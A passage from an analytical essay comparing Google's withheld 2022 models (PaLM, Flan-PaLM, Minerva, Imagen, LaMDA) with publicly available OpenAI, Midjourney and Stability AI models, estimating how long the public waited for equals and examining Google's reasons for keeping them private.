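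Other researchers later picked out 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include naming a shape from the code that draws it, working out whether a logical formula is true, and spotting sarcasm. The set became a common way to compare strong models.

Google reported that PaLM did about as well at programming as the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on computer code and described in 2021. PaLM was trained on only a fiftieth as much Python, which made the result impressively efficient but gave programmers outside Google no reason to prefer it to Codex. Google also fine-tuned a version called PaLM-Coder, which repaired 82.1% of a set of broken C programs, compared with a previous best of 71.7%.

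### Chain-of-thought prompting

PaLM's best-known result was on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which LaMDA had done badly. PaLM solved 58% of them with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, a method Google had also tried on LaMDA. The previous record was 55%, and children aged 9 to 12, for whom the problems are meant, average 60%.

Wei and colleagues illustrate chain-of-thought prompting with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the prompt first includes a similar problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, followed only by the answer, 11. The model then outputs 27 for the apple problem, without intermediate steps, which is wrong. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tennis example also explains that 2 cans of 3 balls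 make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then outputs similar steps for the apple problem, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and reaches the correct answer, 9.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, and everything it has written becomes part of its input. Writing the steps therefore lets it work out the 3 first and then use it. The extra calculation alone doesn't explain the gain. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, the models did no better than with ordinary prompting, and reasoning placed after the answer didn't help either. The reasoning in the examples need not be correct. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) tested Codex on BIG-Bench Hard with worked examples whose logic was deliberately invalid. On average, Codex did almost as well with these as with valid ones, and better than with no reasoning.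 The examples may mostly prompt the model to write out steps, which it must already be able to do.

The technique mattered more than the choice of model. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that three large models solved when given the same eight examples.

| Model | Answers only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (withheld) | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI API) | 15.6 | 46.9 |
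| code-davinci-002, a later Codex (OpenAI API) | 19.7 | 63.1 |

PaLM's score rose to 58.6% when a calculator redid its arithmetic, and this is probably the 58% in Google's announcement. Without writing out its reasoning, PaLM would have scored far below the record.

Google had published the technique in January 2022, so anybody with access to OpenAI's models could use it too, and the later Codex model, code-davinci-002, gained more from it than PaLM did. Wei and colleagues compared the models on ten sets of arithmetic and common-sense problems. When the models wrote out their reasoning, PaLM beat text-davinci-002 on nine sets, by up to 13 points, and tied on the tenth. It beat code-davinci-002 on six sets, by five points at most, and lost on four, including three arithmetic sets where it trailed by six points or more. So PaLM was clearly better at reasoning than the text model most of OpenAI's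 customers would have chosen, and about level with the coding model in the same API.

### What OpenAI was selling by the end of 2022

OpenAI's model names make its progress in 2022 hard to follow. When it released ChatGPT, it described the chatbot as a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, which it had not previously announced (AIwire, 2022). GPT-3.5 was a series of models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. According to OpenAI, the model it fine-tuned into ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, around when Google announced PaLM. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) identifies that model as code-davinci-002. Some of OpenAI's customers had therefore been using GPT-3.5 for months without knowing its name.

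Fu and colleagues also collected scores for the main models on shared tests, mostly with written reasoning.

| Model | Access in 2022 | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Withheld | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned PaLM | Withheld | 70.9% | 66.3% |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI API | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | OpenAI API | 64.5% | 73.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI API, from November | 64.6% | 70.7% |

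PaLM's MMLU score is lower here than the 69.3% above, seemingly because writing out its reasoning hurt more than it helped on multiple-choice questions. When the models are tested the same way, PaLM leads text-davinci-002 by 3 points, compared with its 25-point lead over the original GPT-3, and the other two OpenAI models beat it. All three OpenAI models beat PaLM on BIG-Bench Hard.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a second comparison. It lists OpenAI's own test results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beside the best published few-shot scores, several of which were PaLM's. In the table below, PaLM's MMLU score comes from Tay and colleagues and its GSM8K score from Wei and colleagues.

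| Test | PaLM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 69.3% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 56.9% | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | 26.2% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| School science questions (ARC) | 85.2% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 85.1% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 70.8 | 64.1 | 80.9 |

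PaLM and GPT-3.5 score within a point of each other on three of the six tests. PaLM has a modest lead on two that depend on careful reading, and GPT-3.5 wrote nearly twice as many correct programs. The test conditions slightly favoured GPT-3.5, because OpenAI gave it more worked examples on ARC and DROP than PaLM had. OpenAI also doesn't specify which GPT-3.5 it tested, so the model may have been newer than any on sale in 2022. When Fu and colleagues ran a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it scored 67.3%, a little below PaLM's best score.

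Nobody outside Google could settle the matter because they could not run PaLM. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) came closest. The Stanford group gave 30 models from 12 organisations the same simple prompts and found OpenAI's text-davinci-002 the most accurate overall. They left out PaLM and Gopher, which they expected to be "quite accurate". They did have access to a Megatron-Turing model with 530 billion parameters, almost as many as PaLM, and it came second. Size alone was therefore not enough to beat OpenAI's model, although PaLM might still have done so.

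Liang and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt could move one model's score on one test from 30% to 80%, so small differences between papers mean little. Tay and colleagues, who worked at Google, reported 44.8% for PaLM on BIG-Bench Hard with written reasoning, 17 points below the figure that Fu and colleagues list. OpenAI's public models were easier to check. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* reran Codex on BIG-Bench Hard and closely matched the published scores on all but one task.

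### PaLM after further training

The version of PaLM that Google announced was awkward to use. When given an instruction, it sometimes repeated the input or failed to do what was asked. In October 2022, Google's researchers described two ways to improve it with little extra compute. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) explained them to a wider audience on 29 November, the day before ChatGPT came out.

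Google made Flan-PaLM by fine-tuning PaLM on more than 1,800 language tasks phrased as instructions. Some tasks came with worked examples and some without, and some included written reasoning. The fine-tuning took 0.2% as much computation as the original training, and Flan-PaLM could follow an instruction without being shown examples first. Unlike RLHF, this method didn't need people to rate the model's output, because the tasks already had answers.

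The other way was to continue training PaLM on the same text but with a different task. PaLM had originally been trained only to predict the next token, and now it also had to fill in stretches of text that the researchers had removed. Five days of this training on 512 chips raised its MMLU score to 70.7%, its score on spotting sarcasm from 69% to 86%, and its score on the steps-and-turns task from 55% to 67%. Tay and colleagues also applied the method to a half-trained PaLM, which then performed as well as the finished model with about half the computation. Evidently, Google could still have made some easy improvements to PaLM when it announced the model.

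A version with both kinds of extra training, Flan-U-PaLM, reached 75.4% on MMLU, the best published score at the time. The researchers had the model answer each question many times with written reasoning and took the most common answer. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% with a single attempt, so part of the gap came from the voting. But Flan-PaLM also led text-davinci-003 by six points in Fu and colleagues' table, where the testing methods were more similar. Flan-PaLM was still behind all three OpenAI models on BIG-Bench Hard, so Google had the better model for exam questions that autumn, but not for puzzles.

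The lead was wider in medicine. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (December 2022) reports that Flan-PaLM correctly answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 17 points above the previous best. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 scored between 49% and 59% on official practice materials for the same exam, which candidates need roughly 60% to pass. The questions were different, and the group could not test Flan-PaLM on them because Google had not released it. Still, the gap is probably too large for the difference in questions to explain all of it.

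Google also had a clear lead in difficult mathematics. In June 2022 it described Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva solved 33.6% of MATH, a collection of competition problems, compared with 19.1% for code-davinci-002 and 8.8% for plain PaLM. Minerva was hardly better than PaLM at school arithmetic, and it was worse on the common-sense questions that Tay and colleagues gave to both.

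### GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and made it public seven months later. During those months, Google described its instruction-tuned PaLM models, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and journalists wrote that Google had been keeping the better technology to itself.

GPT-4 was not ready for the public in August, when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for dangers. More than 50 eventually took part, from fields such as chemistry, law, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. An early version would explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home. OpenAI trained later versions to refuse, and reported that the model it released complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. ChatGPT came out while GPT-4 was still unreleased, and OpenAI used data from it to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts before releasing it in March 2023.

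It therefore matters whether the published scores describe the August model or the March one. OpenAI ran the standard tests on the base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet gone through RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI found that the base model and the finished one did equally well on average. Most of GPT-4's measured ability was therefore probably there when the base model's training ended. OpenAI doesn't say when it ran the tests, and further work on the base model after August could have improved it a little.

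GPT-4 beat PaLM on all six tests in the table above, by 2 points on WinoGrande, 17 on MMLU and 41 on HumanEval. Its 92% on GSM8K is the least trustworthy figure, because OpenAI had included some of that test's practice problems in the training data. Some of BIG-bench had also entered the training data by accident, so OpenAI left that test out of its results. There is no such complaint about the MMLU result, where GPT-4 scored, without voting, 11 points above Google's best result with PaLM.

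The medical results are similar. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), a Google paper, compares Flan-PaLM's best scores with GPT-4's on six sets of questions. GPT-4 scored higher on five, including the licensing-exam questions (81.4% to 67.6%). Flan-PaLM scored higher on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts (79.0% to 75.2%). Individual people score about 78% there, so there may be little room to do better.

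Of the text models that Google and OpenAI have described, the strongest one still unreleased in autumn 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-4. It scored 16 points higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, while Google's Flan-U-PaLM scored 5 points higher than GPT-3.5. Google might have had a better model that it never described, but its next model doesn't suggest so. PaLM 2, which Google announced in May 2023, scored 78.3% on MMLU. People who said in December 2022 that the laboratories had stronger models than the public could use were right, but GPT-4 was a better example than any of Google's models.

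### How long the public waited

How long OpenAI's public models took to pass PaLM depends heavily on the subject tested. Fu and colleagues took their figures for code-davinci-002 from papers that first appeared in October 2022, so the model was in use by then.

| Withheld model and test | Announced | First public equal | Catch-up lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, programming | April 2022 | Codex, already on offer | None |
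| PaLM, school arithmetic | April 2022 | code-davinci-002, by October 2022 | Six months at most |
| PaLM, MMLU | April 2022 | GPT-3.5 in November 2022, or GPT-4 in March 2023 | 8 to 11 months |
| PaLM, WinoGrande and DROP | April 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 11 months |
| Minerva, competition mathematics | June 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 9 months |
| Flan-PaLM, MMLU | October 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 5 months |
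| Flan-PaLM, medical licensing questions | December 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Under 3 months |
| GPT-4, all of these | Unannounced; trained by August 2022 | GPT-4 itself, March 2023 | 7 months |

The lag for PaLM on MMLU is a range because it is unclear which version of GPT-3.5 OpenAI tested. If ChatGPT or text-davinci-003 was as good as the version in OpenAI's report, the lag ended in November 2022. If only a later version was, the lag lasted until GPT-4. GPT-4 also overtook Minerva, solving 42.5% of the competition problems.

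PaLM's release lag was longer than any of its catch-up lags. Selected developers got a smaller model through the PaLM API after 11 months, and every Google Cloud customer could use PaLM 2 after 13, if a successor counts as a version. OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on the same day, so its release lag is zero by the usual definition, but seven months if measured from the end of training. The selected developers got access to PaLM on the day GPT-4 came out, so a better model was on sale from the first day outsiders could build on any version of PaLM.

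## Was Imagen ahead of the image generators people could use?

When Google announced Imagen in May 2022, it reported that Imagen's pictures looked better than those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and matched complicated descriptions more often. Nearly all the evidence for this lead comes from Google. Outsiders ran one small comparison, in which Imagen was only slightly ahead. By the end of September, two months before ChatGPT's release, anyone could use DALL-E 2, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, while Google still kept Imagen private.

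### From a sentence to a picture

Imagen converts descriptions into numbers using T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained on about 800 gigabytes of web text. It uses only the encoder, the half of T5-XXL that processes input, which has 4.6 billion parameters. The numbers for each token also depend on the words around it, so "horse" gets different numbers in "a horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse". Google froze the encoder, meaning that training Imagen did not change its parameters.

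A diffusion model with 2 billion parameters then makes the picture. To train it, Google took captioned pictures and mixed each one with random noise:

noisy picture = α × original + σ × noise

When α is large and σ is small, the picture is nearly clean, and when α is close to zero, it is almost all noise. The model receives the noisy picture and its caption and estimates the original. Saharia and colleagues trained it on about 860 million captioned pictures, adjusting its parameters to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the original. To draw something new, Imagen starts with a 64×64 square of pure noise, estimates a clean picture from it, removes a little of the noise and repeats. The starting noise contains no picture, so the caption largely determines the result.

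A technique called classifier-free guidance makes the description count for more. In training, Google blanked out the caption 10% of the time, so the model can estimate the noise in a picture with or without one. When drawing, Imagen makes both estimates at every step and combines them:

estimate = w × (estimate with caption) + (1 − w) × (estimate without caption)

Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.3 with the caption and 0.2 without it. If w is 1, the estimate without the caption has no effect and the result is 0.3. If w is 5, the result is 5 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the difference the caption makes is five times as large.

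High values of w produce pictures that fit the description better but look garish, because many pixel values fall outside the permitted range of −1 to 1. Resetting those values to −1 or 1 flattens the detail. Saharia and colleagues instead set a new limit at each step. If 99.5% of the values lie between −1.6 and 1.6, for example, Imagen resets the few outside that range to −1.6 or 1.6, then divides every value by 1.6.

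The two diffusion models that enlarge the result have 600 million and 400 million parameters. Google trained them on small pictures with added noise, so they learned to repair flaws left by the previous stage. They also receive the description, so Google's researchers could turn a small picture into a painting instead of a photograph by changing the description at this stage to ask for an oil painting.

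The researchers then found that enlarging the first diffusion model from 300 million to 2 billion parameters improved the pictures, but enlarging the text encoder improved them more. They also compared T5-XXL with CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions and had used in DALL-E 2. The two encoders did equally well on simple captions, but on harder ones raters found that the T5-XXL pictures fitted the description better in all 11 categories of prompt. Only the text encoder changed in this test, and the image models were the same size, whereas most comparisons between rival companies' models involve many differences at once. Competitors could use the result too, because Google had released T5's weights years earlier.

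### The FID score

The usual automatic measure of image generators in 2022 was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Martin Heusel and colleagues had introduced in 2017. Researchers take a large set of real photographs and a large set of generated pictures and run both through Inception, an image-recognition network that converts each picture into 2,048 numbers. They then compare the two sets of numbers:

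FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Here r stands for the real pictures and g for the generated ones. Each μ lists the averages for a set, and each Σ is a table of how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal. FID is the squared distance between the average real picture and the average generated one, plus a penalty for any difference in how the two sets vary.

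If Inception gave only one number per picture, the FID formula would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real photographs averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated pictures averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the FID would be 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The FID is 0 when both sets have the same averages and the same variation. A generator that produced the same flawless photograph every time would score badly because its pictures would not vary.

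Google had Imagen generate an image for each of 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Imagen scored 7.27, where lower is better, compared with 10.39 for DALL-E 2, 12.24 for GLIDE, an OpenAI model from late 2021, and 17.89 for the original DALL-E. None of the four had trained on COCO. Imagen also did slightly better than Make-A-Scene, which had trained on COCO and scored 7.55.

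A month later Google matched the result with a different design. Its new model, Parti, generates an image as a 32-by-32 grid of codes, choosing each from a vocabulary of 8,192. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) reported an FID of 7.23, about the same as Imagen's. They trained four sizes of the model, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and found that the largest was best at complicated scenes. They also wrote more than 1,600 test prompts, since COCO's captions describe only things that people had photographed.

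FID compares whole collections of images and does not measure whether any one picture matches its caption. A lower score also does not always mean that people will think the pictures look better. Google measured Imagen's 7.27 with w at only 1.35 in the first stage, a setting that gave the caption little extra weight.

Google therefore also asked people to compare COCO photographs with Imagen pictures made from the same captions. Raters picked Imagen's picture as the more realistic about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The figure rose to about 44% for scenes without people. Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 for how well its pictures fitted the captions, and the real photographs scored 91.9. That left almost no room for a better model to stand out, so Google needed harder prompts.

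### DrawBench

Google's harder test, DrawBench, has about 200 prompts in 11 categories. Some specify colours ("A black apple and a green backpack"), numbers of objects or positions. Others contain misspellings, obscure words or text for the model to write on a sign, and some describe absurd scenes, such as paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter.

Google used 25 raters per prompt category. For every prompt, they saw eight pictures from each of two models and chose which set was of higher quality and which fitted the description better, or marked no preference. They preferred the quality of Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's in all 11 categories, and clearly preferred Imagen's match to the description in seven. Imagen's lead was especially large on colours, positions, long descriptions and written text. DALL-E 2 often put the right colours on the wrong objects. Both models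 did poorly on absurd scenes, although Imagen produced some good pictures of a panda making latte art.

Google wrote the test, hired the raters and entered its own model, so it could have biased the result in many ways, even by accident. Two of the categories came from efforts to probe DALL-E 2, one from a critique by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and colleagues and the other from a Reddit forum devoted to the model. Prompts known for defeating one model tend to favour a different one. OpenAI had already acknowledged that DALL-E 2 was weak at colours and lettering, two of the areas where Imagen won most easily. Google also made no attempt to exclude careless raters, partly to save time.

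There are still reasons to believe some of the result. Google used random samples instead of picking Imagen's best, and OpenAI's researchers let Google use their DALL-E 2 pictures. The choice of prompts does not easily explain Imagen's win on quality in every category, because a prompt that confuses DALL-E 2 about which object is blue need not make its pictures look worse. Imagen's lead in following descriptions is more doubtful. Outsiders could try the DrawBench prompts on DALL-E 2 but not on Imagen.

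### Five prompts and a bet

One outsider, the blogger Scott Alexander, did get prompts to Imagen. In June 2022 he bet a reader that by 2025 an image generator would be able to draw at least three of five awkward scenes, given ten attempts at each. The scenes included a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. That September, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he announced that Imagen had drawn three of the scenes and Parti two, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had drawn none. Imagen would not draw people, so its scenes had robots instead.

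Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI output, asked ten of its raters to check the images. They agreed that Imagen had drawn the robot looking at a cat in a top hat, but split five to five over the llama, whose bell looked more like a globe. The other three scenes failed, including the third one that Alexander had counted as a success, in which no rater thought the robot looked like a farmer.

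Surge then had 20 raters compare Imagen's pictures with new ones from DALL-E 2, without telling them which was which. The raters preferred Imagen on three of the five prompts and DALL-E 2 on the other two. One of Imagen's wins was uncertain, because the prompt "a robot in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" might mean that the robot is wearing the hat. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won.

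Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, complained that Google had ignored his repeated requests for access. He said it had also gone almost four months without answering an offer from Tristan Thrush, the lead creator of a much larger test called Winoground. Winoground tests whether a system can distinguish captions that use the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants. Marcus accused Google of giving a friendly writer exclusive access instead. Alexander replied that Google had no part in the idea, and that he had gone around begging and a reader who worked there had got permission to run the prompts.

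Whatever Google's motives were, Marcus is right that five prompts with ten attempts each are too few to show much. Imagen probably made better-looking pictures than DALL-E 2 in 2022. It probably also followed complicated descriptions somewhat better, though by less than the DrawBench results suggest.

### Google's reasons for withholding Imagen

Saharia and colleagues gave Google's reasons for withholding Imagen in their paper. People could use an image generator to harass others or spread misinformation, and the training data was also a concern. About 400 million of the captioned pictures came from LAION-400M, a public collection gathered from the web with little checking, and an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in it. Google had filtered only some of its training data, and the researchers concluded that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

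Google's researchers also reported that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to assign jobs to men and women along Western stereotypes. They saw social and cultural biases even in pictures of objects and events. Imagen was also worse at drawing people than other things, as the realism test had found.

The paper bases its finding of stereotypes on small internal checks and gives no measurements. Imagen's poor pictures of people also made it less useful for faking photographs of them, which somewhat undercuts the concern about misinformation. But the concern about LAION was specific, and the researchers admitted that withholding the model kept outsiders from auditing it. They promised to look for a way of releasing such models that would balance the value of outside auditing against the risks of release.

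By September, when Alexander's prompts were run on Imagen, Google had a filter that blocked all human figures. The filter crudely addressed several of Google's published objections to releasing Imagen, but Google still did not open the model to the public. Google was also cautious with its chatbots, so the problems particular to Imagen may not fully explain why it was withheld.

### What the other developers did

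OpenAI had many of the same worries about DALL-E 2 and gave people access gradually. It began in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), it started inviting a million people from the waitlist on 20 July, giving them some free images each month and selling more at $15 for 115 prompts.

Before that expansion, OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from the training data and tightened its filters against violent, sexual and political content. It blocked uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. When a prompt such as "CEO" did not specify race or gender, the system now varied the people it drew. These measures addressed almost the same problems Google had listed in May. OpenAI gave no figures for how well they worked, but it credited early users with helping it find weaknesses.

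OpenAI dropped the waitlist for DALL-E 2 on 28 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). By then more than 1.5 million people were using it to make over 2 million pictures a day.

Midjourney, a much smaller company, had already opened its generator to everyone in July through the chat service Discord. Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* found few safeguards beyond a list of blocked words, and Midjourney had published nothing about its training data. The generator was good at fantasy landscapes and imitations of artistic styles, but The Decoder's *Midjourney* still ranked DALL-E 2 first "by a wide margin". Midjourney was cheaper, at $10 for 200 prompts, and How-To Geek (2022) noted that it had no waiting list.

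Stability AI gave the public the most access to its model. In August it gave Stable Diffusion, which lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures, to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). On 22 August Stability AI and its partners at LMU Munich and the company Runway released the weights to everyone. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the memory needed at 6.9 gigabytes, which a good home graphics card has. The package included a safety filter that users could adjust and a licence that made them responsible for using the model ethically.

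Google's fear of misuse is a much stronger argument against releasing a model's weights than against admitting users from a waitlist, because with a waitlist the developer keeps control of the model. Google's paper ruled out releasing the code or a public demo, but its reasons do not explain why Google could not give access to a few hundred trusted users, as OpenAI had done in April.

### When did the public have an equal?

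The clearest case of the public catching up is DeepFloyd IF, a copy of Imagen released on 28 April 2023 by DeepFloyd, a laboratory belonging to Stability AI. Willison (2023), in *IF by DeepFloyd Lab*, described it as based on Google's paper, and one of DeepFloyd's own pages calls it "DeepFloyd-IF (Imagen Free)". Its design is nearly identical to Imagen's, with a frozen T5-XXL encoder, a diffusion model that produces a 64×64 picture and two models that enlarge it. DeepFloyd made the first diffusion model more than twice the size of Imagen's, at 4.3 billion parameters, and trained it on about a billion captioned pictures from a later LAION collection. DeepFloyd IF scored an FID of 6.66 on COCO, better than Imagen's 7.27.

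Anyone could try DeepFloyd IF in an online demo or download its weights, but the licence allowed only non-commercial research. Stability AI also held back the final upscaler at first and suggested using one from Stable Diffusion instead. The Decoder reported that running the largest version at full resolution required a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. When Willison asked it for a raccoon holding a sign that read "I will eat your trash", it got the words slightly wrong. Nobody compared DeepFloyd IF with Imagen side by side, so the claim that it matched Imagen is based on FID.

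In January 2024 Surge tried Alexander's five scenes again for *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. DALL-E 3 drew two of the five correctly, compared with one for Imagen under Surge's grading in 2022. Nobody had run the test in between, so a public model may have matched Imagen much earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o drew all five correctly in June 2025. OpenAI had also been slow to release GPT-4o's image generation.

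| Way of judging Imagen | First known public equal | Catch-up lag from May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FID on COCO | DeepFloyd IF, April 2023 | 11 months |
| Five scenes, each right or wrong | DALL-E 3, by January 2024 | 20 months at most |
| Five scenes, side by side | DALL-E 2, if losing three to two counts as equal | None |
| DrawBench | Unknown, as outsiders could not run Imagen | Unknown |

The lag in the third row is zero because a waitlist is counted as public access. If public access began only when anyone could sign up for DALL-E 2, the lag was four months.

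Imagen's release lag was nearly 14 months, or about 20 if access for approved cloud customers does not count as a release. Measured by FID, publicly available image generators caught up with Imagen about three months before Google made it available even to paying customers. DeepFloyd released its copy of Imagen 12 days before Google let the first selected cloud customers try the original.

### Image generation before ChatGPT

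By 3 November 2022, more than 3 million people were using DALL-E to make over 4 million pictures a day, and developers could now build it into their own products, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Companies were already competing to release image generators to the public before ChatGPT came out four weeks later.

Google had previewed its city and monster demos for AI Test Kitchen the day before. In the city demo, users would pick a theme such as pumpkins or denim, and Imagen would generate toy-like buildings. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Text-To-Image AI Model Imagen*, said that OpenAI and Stability AI were rushing to sell their models and wondered whether Google would ever consider its own safe enough to release outside the app.

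ChatGPT therefore did not end the withholding of image generators in general, because three developers had already opened theirs to everyone. It could still have led Google to open up Imagen. Popular rivals had been public for months while Google offered only narrow uses of Imagen, such as making pictures of pumpkin houses, but selected cloud customers got Imagen itself within six months of ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT did change Google's decision, the effect was slow. People could not type any description into a Google chatbot and get a picture until about 14 months after ChatGPT appeared.

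## Why did Google keep these models private?

Google's executives held chatbots to much the same standard as the search engine, and by that standard Meena and LaMDA were wrong or offensive too often to release. Fear for Google's reputation has the best support of the usual explanations, because both managers who defended the decision not to release the models and a researcher who resigned over that decision give this fear as a reason. The evidence that Google was protecting its advertising revenue is weaker, and there is very little evidence that cost held it back.

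### From Meena to AI Test Kitchen

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Fox Business republished in March 2023. The article relies heavily on unnamed sources, though Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager, and Blake Lemoine, the engineer who called LaMDA sentient, spoke under their own names.

The chatbot Meena began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube. Noam Shazeer later joined him. Shazeer had helped develop the transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-3 and LaMDA. He told the venture capital firm a16z that they moved the chatbot onto giant models and it became an "internal viral sensation". Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research at the time, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that employees stuck at home during the pandemic enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch.

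When Google published its paper on Meena in 2020, the team also wanted to release at least a limited version of the chatbot. OpenAI had similarly given researchers a version of GPT-2 while withholding the rest. According to Nemade, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to give outside researchers access, add the chatbot to Google Assistant and later offer a public demo, but executives repeatedly turned them down.

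They made some progress with Assistant, the voice-operated helper that more than 500 million people a month used for tasks such as checking the weather. Its team began experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives stopped short of allowing a public demo.

In May 2021 Pichai presented LaMDA at I/O, Google's annual conference, using two prerecorded conversations in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared them days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. Google publicly linked LaMDA to its main products, naming Assistant, Search and its Workspace office software as ones it hoped to make more conversational, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020*. At the time, it refused to let anyone outside the company try LaMDA.

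When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave Google, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. In 2022 the company released Character.AI, which let users create chatbots that imitated well-known figures such as Socrates or generic roles such as psychologist.

A safety team at Google was checking LaMDA against a long list of possible problems. The team had nobody to test for bias, so it borrowed Blake Lemoine from another team. He told Futurism in 2023 that he put LaMDA through many conversations and activities and passed anything troubling to its developers, who could retrain it. He also came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. He said so publicly in June 2022, and Google fired him in July, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried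 it's behind the times*. Google said his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its employment and data-security rules.

Lemoine also says that his warnings stopped a release, but has given two dates for it. In the Journal's account, Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference and decided against it once his conclusions began causing controversy inside the company. He told Futurism that Google was about to release something in the autumn of 2022 and cancelled it, partly because of safety concerns he had raised. There may have been two plans, or he may have misremembered one. No one else in either article confirms his story. He described himself as a latecomer who was never directly on the team that built LaMDA, so he probably knew more about its safety tests than about plans to launch it.

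At the May conference, Google instead announced AI Test Kitchen, an app with three set tasks, which it opened to a small number of users in August. This was the first time Google had let the public talk to Meena's successor, more than two years after the Meena team first asked for a limited release.

### The AI Principles

Pichai announced Google's AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a US military contract to identify possible drone targets with AI. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* lists the seven principles: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be offered only for uses that fit the other six.

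Google had good reason to worry about safety, because LaMDA still broke some of the rules in the company's own tests. Lemoine told Futurism that LaMDA also psychoanalysed users in his testing, because Google had trained it to help them with their needs. He warned the company that people in distress would turn to such a system and that it was not built to deal with them.

But the principles require tests for safety without saying how many bad replies are too many, so a manager could cite them to block almost any chatbot, or could decide that a somewhat better one complied. The principles also don't explain why Google kept outside researchers away from Meena. A rude chatbot was unlikely to do much harm to a few dozen academics who knew what they were testing, and they could have helped measure the bias that concerned Google. They might also have published its worst replies, which would have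 hurt Google's image more than anyone's safety.

A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years". Google therefore probably had reasons besides safety and fairness.

### Tay, Timnit Gebru and Google's reputation

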